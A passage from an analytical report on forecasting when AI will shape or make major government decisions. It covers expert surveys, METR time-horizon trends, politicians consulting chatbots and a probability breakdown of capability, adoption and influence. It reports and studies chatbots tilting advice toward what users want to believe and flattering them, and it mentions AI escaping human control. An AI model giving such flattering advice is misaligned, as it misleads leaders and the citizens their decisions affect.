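| Source of the spread | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
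| How much growth a given scenario would bring | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI therefore contributed about 50 times as much to the spread in forecasts as disagreement about its capabilities. But most of the spread came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

The 0.3% is small partly because these economists expected similar growth in every scenario. If rapid progress would add only about a percentage point to growth, whether it occurs has little effect on a growth forecast. Among people who thought it would bring growth of 30%, disagreement about capability could account for much more of the spread in forecasts. The scenarios are also broad, so two economists may have imagined different AI systems under the same label. Karger and colleagues believe this had a limited effect, because respondents'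 written explanations suggested that they understood the scenarios in similar ways.

They also warn that respondents may have relied too heavily on the past, since the survey displayed historical data prominently. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts. A belief that institutions change slowly would explain the similar forecasts, but so would anchoring on historical growth.

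The sample is another reason for caution. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. Weighting the economists' answers to better match those invited made little difference.

Economic growth is an indirect guide to whether people or AI make decisions. A central bank could let AI set interest rates without any visible change in growth, and an economy could grow at 4% while human committees still made all the decisions.

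### Whether AI could spread faster than electricity

The main objection to the slow view is that AI is software and can spread quickly. Factory owners had to buy motors, lay wires and put up buildings, whereas an AI company can deliver a new model overnight to anyone with a phone or computer. Narayanan answers that having access to AI is different from using it. He cites figures that show 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. But these are early figures, and AI systems can now carry out much longer tasks.

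A more serious objection is that AI might do the reorganising itself. Electric motors couldn't design factories, so people had to work out new layouts and teach one another to use them. An AI system might redesign a company's procedures, write the software and train the staff. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AI systems. Companies could pay people to record any work that AI can't yet do, then train AI on the recordings. Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this would make AI like earlier technologies.

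The objection to this view is strongest for new companies, which have no old procedures to replace. It is weaker for public institutions because they have no new rivals to copy and often can't reorganise until the law changes. An AI system could draft that law in seconds, but Parliament would still have to vote for it.

Comparing companies built around AI with older competitors would be more useful than tracking scores on AI tests. Higher scores won't settle the dispute, because both sides can accept that AI will keep improving. If the new companies quickly took customers from the old ones, and the old ones then copied their structure, the electrification comparison would look much weaker. It would look stronger if older companies used AI heavily for years but kept the same managers approving the same decisions.

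The economists' forecasts also provide a test of this view. If AI assisted with well over 24% of working hours in 2030, it would have spread faster than the median economist expected even if AI capabilities progressed rapidly.

Reliability also affects how soon institutions hand over decisions. The abstract of a May 2026 talk, listed by SUpost (2026), proposes testing AI on messy real-world tasks and measuring its reliability separately from its capability. If institutions start handing over decisions soon after AI becomes reliable at them, unreliability was probably the main obstacle. If they still refuse years later, the obstacle is more likely law, habit or a deliberate choice to keep people in charge, which better AI alone would do little to remove.

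## The view that AI shapes decisions through advice before it has authority

On a third view, the date when AI gains formal authority matters less than when decision-makers come to rely on its summaries, options and drafts. Laws and habits that keep people in charge do not stop a minister from asking a chatbot what to do, so AI could settle decisions at levels 2 and 3 without any change in the law. For example, an interest rate committee could keep voting for decades while a language model determined which options its members took seriously.

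The other two views are compatible with AI shaping decisions through advice before it has authority. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* gets its way mostly through advice, and the obstacles that slow levels 4 and 5 have less effect at the lower levels. The main disagreement is about what to watch, since people who hold the third view care less about who signs a decision than about how often the signer departs from what the AI proposed.

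### From selecting facts to supplying the text

A minister who asks a chatbot for a summary of pensions policy gets a few facts out of thousands. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Germany and Switzerland, points out in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* that such a summary already contains choices about what to leave out and what to present as the consensus. Checking the summary for errors won't reveal a study it left out, though it can catch a made-up quotation, such as the one from ChatGPT that Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, used in a speech. She apologised in August 2025, according to the OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025).

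The next step is for AI to frame the options. AlgorithmWatch asked a language model to answer two emails about regulating AI, both of which asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The first, from the office of a centre-left German politician, favoured strong rules. The second, from the office of the centre-right politician Friedrich Merz, raised concerns about the burden on companies. The model replied to the first that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to the second that it favoured caution, each time with "medium confidence".

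The emails named different politicians and also expressed different worries, so the test doesn't show which difference changed the answer. The instructions also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. AlgorithmWatch calls its tests small-scale and found other cases where such changes made no difference. Still, an official in either office who saw only one reply couldn't have told that the assessment depended on who was asking.

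In the last step, AI supplies the text that people adopt. In December 2025 the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, told ChatGPT to rewrite another Georgia community's proposed data centre rules as a Kingsland ordinance. Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, reports that the city council passed the result unanimously some months later. One member praised the work without knowing who had put it together.

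The council had full authority and used it, but the case is weaker evidence of AI influence than it looks, because much of the policy probably came from the other community's draft. It is also unclear how much AI influenced the policies in the roughly 300 motions that Swedish members of parliament wrote with chatbot help in one session, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*. The researchers used software to detect AI use of any kind, so a motion could be counted whether a chatbot suggested the policy or only tidied the sentences.

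### Leaders who consult chatbots

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used AI tools such as ChatGPT for a "second opinion". *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes the kind of question he asked: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" The Guardian's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'* (2025) reports that technology experts criticised him and a newspaper accused him of falling for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis".

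By his own description, Kristersson was using AI at levels 1 and 2. Asking AI whether to think the opposite could even give a leader more options to consider. But a second opinion has more influence on someone who doesn't seek a third, and Kristersson did not say how often the answers changed his mind.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular. He gives them unstructured thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements may be sincere if the ministry counts this as private thinking, but it is hard to see how a minister could keep such thinking out of his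 job.

In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini that supported his side of a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. Na Kyung-won, an opposition politician, then consulted Gemini too and received a warning that one justification for their attendance could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, reports that Na accused Lee of wording his question to get the answer he wanted. Lee's office said he had used Gemini to check legal facts, not to make government decisions.

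The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo sees a general danger here. AI may hand leaders "their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis", Yarhi-Milo (2026) writes in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*

Egorov and Sonin (2026) study this danger with a formal model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. The AI in the model knows more than the person it advises, and its objective rewards both accuracy and how well off the person feels. It therefore tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe, and someone who doesn't expect the tilt mistakes it for information.

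Someone who expects biased advice can discount the predictable part, but Egorov and Sonin find that this person still learns less, because the advice varies less with the facts. Suppose a chatbot praises a prime minister's tax cut whether or not the cut would work well. A prime minister who knows this can ignore the praise, but still won't learn whether the cut would work well.

### The tariff formula of April 2025

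In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs, including high rates on some very poor countries that buy few American goods. Observers inferred a formula from the rates, then found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. Some concluded that officials had taken it from a chatbot. AlgorithmWatch repeats the suggestion but calls it "admittedly unprovable".

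The match has other possible explanations. The formula was simple, so officials could have devised it themselves, or they could have found it in the same kind of writing that chatbots learn from. An investigator would need the officials' drafts and any chat records from before the announcement to tell these possibilities apart.

Even if those records showed that an official asked a chatbot, they might not show whether the administration would have chosen similar tariffs without it. The chatbots' answers also included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic and risky. If the administration used the formula and ignored those warnings, it was choosing the advice that suited it, which is different from letting AI decide.

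Evidence that someone consulted an AI doesn't prove that its advice influenced them either. In November 2026 the British government confirmed that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech by the prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026), the government said nobody used the suggestions. Outsiders could check that only by comparing the drafts.

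### How often people rely on AI advice

The third view depends on people relying on AI advice, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that few studies have observed this reliance directly. Their strongest claim is that the conditions for widespread delegation are emerging fast. They also note that decades of research on automation found no single pattern, since some people trust machines too much and others reject them after seeing one mistake.

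*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to observing behaviour. Its four authors, two of whom were at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mainly measured the potential for harm.

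One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three problems. Asking for input on a minor decision counted as mild, while handing over many decisions across different parts of life counted as severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of severe meets it even when the human chose moderate.

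Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. Signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

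The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those on software development. False beliefs came more often from the chatbot agreeing with what the user already thought than from invented facts. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with more potential for harm received more approval than average. This fits the worry that AI will tell leaders what they want to hear and that leaders will like it.

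But the study does not show how leaders behave. A minister has officials and political opponents who will challenge a bad idea, unlike someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner. However, one misleading conversation with a finance minister could affect millions of people, so a low rate of such conversations would be less reassuring in government.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest testing this more directly by giving people AI advice that conflicts with their own view or with expert advice, and counting how often they follow the AI. Researchers could also measure whether people who use AI search less for other information. If officials took such tests every year, the results could show roughly when they went from consulting AI to relying on it. Without such tests, the third view has no date that anyone could check. Experiments on over-reliance measure part of this, though they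 belong with the question of whether a person who approves an AI's decision is still the one making it.

### When many deciders use the same few models

AI advice may help each person who takes it and still make a group worse at deciding. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this danger a "monoculture of advice". They borrow the idea from Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that society can be worse off when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, even if it makes each of them more accurate.

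If five committee members each judge correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time, because the others usually outvote a member who is wrong. If all five instead follow a model that is right 90% of the time, each member becomes more accurate, but the committee is now right only 90% of the time, because all five are wrong whenever the model is.

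Real committee members also make related mistakes, since they read the same papers and often had similar training. They would therefore lose less by sharing a model, and a much more accurate model could make up for that loss. If the human figures stayed the same, a model that was right 97% of the time would improve the committee.

It is also uncertain how uniform the advice would be. Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, reports on an analysis in which six chatbots handled political questions very differently. Lee and Na received conflicting answers from the same chatbot. If chatbots tailor their answers to each user, the problem may be that they reinforce existing disagreements rather than produce a false consensus. The evidence that chatbots flatter users therefore partly undercuts the argument that their advice would be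 uniform.

Officials in the same ministry are more likely to receive similar answers from chatbots, because they tend to share assumptions and may ask similar questions. AlgorithmWatch warns that their apparent agreement may only reflect the similarity of those answers. If three departments asked the same model and made the same recommendation, a minister might mistake their agreement for strong confirmation.

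### Voters

Elections are major decisions too, and voters increasingly ask chatbots for guidance. The best evidence of correlated advice comes from an experiment during Japan's February 2026 general election. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes how Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki created 36,300 imaginary voters with different backgrounds and views on 12 issues, then asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which party each voter should support.

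When the voters had left-leaning views, all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held broadly similar positions. Three of the five often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party when they had no information about a voter's views, so the models had no uniform left-wing bias. Hall and Miyazaki traced the pattern to the sources the models could read. Major Japanese news organisations block AI companies' software from their websites, but the Communist Party's newspaper is free and open, and the models treated it as ordinary journalism.

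A voter who checked one company's model against another's would have gained false confidence, because the models shared a source of bias. The same could happen to a government that bought AI from several suppliers as a safeguard. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall says companies have gone so far to keep their models from seeming biased that the models often repeat political claims instead of evaluating them. The experiment measured recommendations to imaginary voters, so it is not evidence that the Communist Party gained any votes.

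### Whether human advisers are any different

One objection to the third view is that leaders have always depended on other people's summaries and drafts. An official who decides which three options reach the cabinet already has real authority, in the sense Park takes from Aghion and Tirole. The Kingsland council member would have known no more about the ordinance's author if a junior lawyer had written it. AI may also be the better adviser. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that it can improve poor decisions and suggest alternatives people would not have considered.

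The computer scientist Joanna Bryson partly agrees with the objection. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) treats control over leaders as a problem with or without AI, and argues that powerful people need a network around them that holds them to account. People can check the sources a chatbot names, just as they can check a human adviser's, but Bryson says there is no reason to believe the chatbot's answer came from those sources.

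The usual reply to the objection is that AI advice differs from human advice in scale and uniformity. A human adviser serves one minister or a few, whereas the same model can advise every ministry, the opposition and foreign governments on the same day. The Japanese experiment supports the claim of uniformity, but the conflicting answers in South Korea count against it.

The argument about scale is stronger because it does not require identical answers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that if offices across government use the same few models, a small number of AI companies could gain power by nudging the models' answers in a direction they prefer. A human adviser with a hidden loyalty would have to win over each office separately.

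Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also argue that people can question human advisers and hold them responsible, while an AI system has no professional duty or liability. This difference is smaller inside an institution, where an official usually passes on the AI's advice and can be held responsible for it. Chatbots also leave a written record, unlike spoken advice. The public knows how Kingsland's ordinance came about because a news organisation obtained the city manager's chat logs through a public records request.

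Governments do not always release such records. After a request from the magazine *New Scientist*, the British government published seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. AlgorithmWatch reports that the government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious".

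## How the timing is forecast, and how reliable the forecasts are

People who estimate when AI will influence major decisions mostly survey experts, extend trends in AI capabilities, compare AI with earlier technologies, or write year-by-year scenarios. Nearly all their forecasts are about capability or adoption. Very few forecasters ask when an institution will let an AI system make a decision, which is what the three views disagree about.

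### Expert panels

The organisers of an expert panel choose its members, write a question precise enough to score later, ask each member for a probability or a range of dates, and report the median answer. Members can draw on anything they know, including trends, history and how their own organisations work. The result depends heavily on who takes part and how the organisers word the question.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of surveys, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Its panellists include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and the institute also surveys members of the public. In the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches skilled people across most mental work. The Forecasting Research Institute's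 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a stricter definition. A commercially available system counts as AGI only if:

- it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job
- running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

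Experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and they see a 20% chance that it doesn't, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5. It passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, 111 national security practitioners gave a much earlier median best guess of 2032 for "AGI-like" systems (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*).

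| | LEAP experts | Security practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists | 111 US-based practitioners, 87% of whom have worked in government |
| What counts as AGI | Better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation, within a cost limit | AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains |
| Median date | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2032 |
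| What "80%" refers to | The median expert's probability that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100 | The share of respondents whose best guess was 2035 or earlier |

The practitioners' definition has no cost limit and doesn't specify whether "human-level" means as good as an average worker or an excellent one. A system that matched typical staff in most offices but cost 20 times as much might meet this definition, though it would fail LEAP's on both cost and performance.

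The samples differ too. The think tank recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It invited 350 people, and just under a third completed the survey. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample may contain too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they were well informed but not typical of the officials who would decide whether to use AI.

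They also write that the practitioners' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*) and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI. That agreement depends on which forecasters one picks, since LEAP's superforecasters gave a median 15 years later than the practitioners'.

Nobody asked both groups the same question, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from differences between the groups and how much from differences between the definitions.

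### How wording changes the answer

The wording of a survey question can change the forecast date by decades. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date for full automation was 2047 if the question was about tasks and 2116 if it was about occupations. One might expect the two dates to be close, since an occupation consists largely of tasks, though some respondents may think a job involves more. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers. Earlier summaries gave only the answers about tasks, and therefore only the earlier date.

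Probability estimates are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they had to give a percentage, and one in 15 million when they had to give odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

Bouchard (2025) cites both examples in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, which criticises a question from LEAP's first wave. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match. It reported the answers as probabilities, so the average expert appeared to see a 23% chance of rapid progress.

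But the share of votes a panellist expects an outcome to get can differ from the probability they give it. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25% for rapid progress.

The institute asked this unusual question so that it could reward accurate predictions. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. A co-author of the report defended this approach in reply to Bouchard, but by early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

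The AGI question from 2026 also depends on what panellists will think, but it avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that more than half of them will agree. It could still produce late dates, because someone who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument among colleagues, should answer 2050.

Bouchard originally objected that even the slow scenario, in which AI handles half of day-long freelance software jobs, involved a lot of progress, and that panellists could not choose a scenario in which progress stopped. The institute's author replied that panellists who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. At least for software, the past year has made the scenario look less ambitious than Bouchard thought.

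### Extending the trend in AI capability

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a given success rate. The method has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. AI models attempt the same tasks.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
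4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, and METR plots it against the model's release date.

A time horizon of 27 hours means that the AI has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, not that the AI works for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are shorter because the AI has to succeed more often.

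METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days (6.4 months) since 2019. Growth has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

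To extend the trend, a forecaster assumes that doubling continues at a fixed rate. If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be:

- *H* × 2^(*m*/*d*)

If a 27-hour horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 270 hours after one year and 2,700 after two, which is more than a year of full-time work. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would reach only about 290 hours after two years, or seven working weeks. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether the recent speed-up will last, which can't be determined from the trend alone.

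The measurements behind the trend are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

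A doubling may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models had passed the 2-to-30-minute range by March 2025, so it can't explain the fast growth since then.

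### From software tasks to policy judgment

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and AI does not improve equally at everything. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) lists the focus on software as an important limitation of the original measurements. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI companies can train a model on millions of such problems and reward it for each correct solution.

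They can't do this with interest rate decisions, which are few and hard to score. The length of the task isn't the main obstacle. A rate-setting meeting probably involves less than 27 hours of discussion, so if length were all that mattered, AI could already replace it about half the time.

METR has started to include tasks that require judgment in its evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review* on the results. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models are improving on such tasks too. METR rated recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below"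 it.

Designing a test is more like policy work than fixing a program is, because people have to argue about whether the result is good, but it is still not policy work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, which would leave forecasters with no trend to extend.

Ordinary work inside companies may also be harder for AI than METR's tests. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models perform worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with METR's trend extended to September 2026, which gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which would put those estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes.

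This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction from a general index of AI capability, not a METR measurement. Employees may also assign some tasks that are impossible or too vague to complete. If such tasks made up more than a fifth of requests of every length, even a perfect AI could not reach an 80% success rate. But government work also includes many vague requests, so the shorter horizons may better predict what a ministry would experience.

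### Comparison with earlier technologies

A forecaster can also measure how long an earlier technology took to change institutions and apply the same delay to AI. Electricity took about four decades to raise manufacturing productivity noticeably, and steam power took about six. Unlike capability trends, this method accounts for how slowly people reorganise their work.

Forecasts based on past technologies depend on which technology the forecaster chooses and which year they count from. If they count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the comparison with electricity gives the early 2060s and the comparison with steam gives the early 2080s. If they count from 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, both dates are a decade earlier. Forecasters have no agreed way to make these choices, and there are too few past cases to show how much the delay normally varies.

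LEAP's panellists disagree about what to compare AI with. The institute asked them where AI will rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. The scale puts credit cards at level 7. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8, with electricity, a 24% chance of level 9, with agriculture, and an 11% chance of level 10, with the rise of humans.

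A higher level on the scale doesn't imply an earlier date, because the scale measures how much a technology matters rather than how fast it spreads. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread across the world. So someone could expect AI to matter more than electricity and still expect central banks to change slowly.

### Written scenarios

Scenario writers start from the present, decide what would most plausibly happen next, and repeat this until they reach the outcome that interests them. Because they can combine capability trends with guesses about companies, voters and governments, a scenario is more likely than a survey or a trend to date a handover to AI. In *AI 2027*, for example, AI becomes the central planner of special economic zones in 2028.

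The weakness of a scenario as a forecast is that many things have to happen as written. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 35% chance of happening. Adding detail makes a scenario more convincing to many readers but less likely to happen. Scenarios are more useful for showing how a handover could happen than for estimating its probability.

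One new estimate can also shift a scenario's dates a long way. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues had settled on 2027, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A date that can move by about a year in three months is a poor basis for a ten-year plan, even though it is sensible to change a forecast in response to evidence.

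The four methods also share much of their evidence. The scenarios use METR's measurements, and LEAP's panellists know about METR's chart because the institute asks them to forecast it. So if a panel, a trend and a scenario all gave the same year, they would not be three independent confirmations.

### How past forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, so the evidence on accuracy comes from short-term questions, mostly about how AI will perform on tests. Forecasters have usually guessed too low on these.

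In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. The institute had previously found that domain experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other AI tests.

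The miss was less dramatic than it sounds, because the set contained only 15 problems. A reader noted in a comment under the institute's post that GPT-5.2 solved five, while four earlier models had solved three between them. So the new model added only two problems to those AI systems could already solve collectively.

When LEAP's April 2026 survey opened, METR's 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is almost exactly what a doubling time of seven months would produce. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

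The same experts expected progress to slow down after that. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. From 1.5 hours, the seven-month trend would reach eight hours about 17 months later, in September 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but when they made their forecasts, METR had already found signs that the trend was speeding up.

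A forecast can also look worse early on than it does later. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of it being above 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a time horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original prediction, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

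*AI 2027* projected faster progress for 2025 than was measured. Still, the panels' record of underestimating progress is a reason to move their capability dates earlier. It is unclear how much earlier, because a system can do far better than expected on a programming test without getting much closer to outperforming professionals in every occupation.

The record contains almost no evidence of how accurately experts forecast changes in institutions. Experts who underestimated GPT-5.2 may be right, or far too optimistic, about how soon a finance ministry will change its procedures. Testing this would require a series of short-term questions about institutions, such as how many central banks will next year publish a policy decision that began as an AI recommendation.

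### Forecasts about who decides

A few forecasts come close to addressing decision authority. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Losing control of AI is also different from voluntarily handing decisions to it. The 2026 LEAP survey asked whether AI will make people better or worse at difficult decisions. About 58% of experts and 37% of the public expected people to get better, but this doesn't establish who will make the decisions.

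Gartner (2026) predicts that at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decision-making by 2028. The consultancy sells technology advice to governments, and its press release urges their technology chiefs to reorganise around automated decision-making. It therefore benefits if they believe that most other governments are about to adopt it.

Gartner's commercial interest is a reason to check how it made the forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Gartner gives no method. Its press release describes a survey of 138 people in government organisations, but the answers it reports are about obstacles and priorities, not plans to automate decisions. For example, 41% named disconnected strategies as a key challenge.

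The forecast would also be easy to fulfil without much change, since a government that let one agent approve parking permits could count towards the 80%. Because the forecast concerns routine decisions, its coming true would provide little evidence about major ones. Gartner also expects that by 2029, 70% of government agencies will require explanations and human involvement for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. Officials would then keep authority over appeals, exceptions and high-risk cases. Britain's benefits system is a reason to doubt the 2028 date, because legal permission there has not led to automated decisions.

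### Combining capability, adoption and influence

With so few direct forecasts, one can estimate the chance of AI settling a type of major decision by breaking it into three parts:

- P(capable) × P(adopted if capable) × P(decisive if adopted)

"Capable" means that AI can do the analysis as well as the institution's best staff. "Adopted" means that the institution uses it for this decision. "Decisive" means that the AI's proposal usually settles the outcome, whether or not a person formally approves it. All three refer to the same institution and deadline, such as a particular central bank by 2035.

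The following numbers are invented for illustration. An optimist about AI's progress and influence might estimate 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, or about one chance in five. A sceptic might estimate 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, or about one in 80. The optimist's result is 17.5 times the sceptic's, although none of their three estimates differs by more than a factor of three.

To find out what drives the gap, the sceptic can adopt the optimist's estimates one at a time:

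| Estimates the sceptic changes | Sceptic's new result | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.036 | 3 times |
| Adoption, from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.028 | 2.3 times |
| Decisiveness, from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.030 | 2.5 times |
| Adoption and decisiveness together | 0.070 | 5.8 times |

Capability is the largest single cause of the gap, but adoption and decisiveness together account for more of it. If the two agreed on 0.6 for capability but kept their other estimates, the optimist's result would still be almost six times the sceptic's.

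Each estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions hold, or the calculation counts the same doubt more than once. Suppose the optimist believes the bank will adopt AI only if it is capable. The overall chance of adoption is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. Using 0.42 in the formula instead of 0.7 would count the doubt about capability twice and lower the result from 0.21 to 0.126. Forecasters can easily make this mistake when they take the adoption and capability figures from different surveys, since the adoption figure usually includes respondents' doubts about capability.

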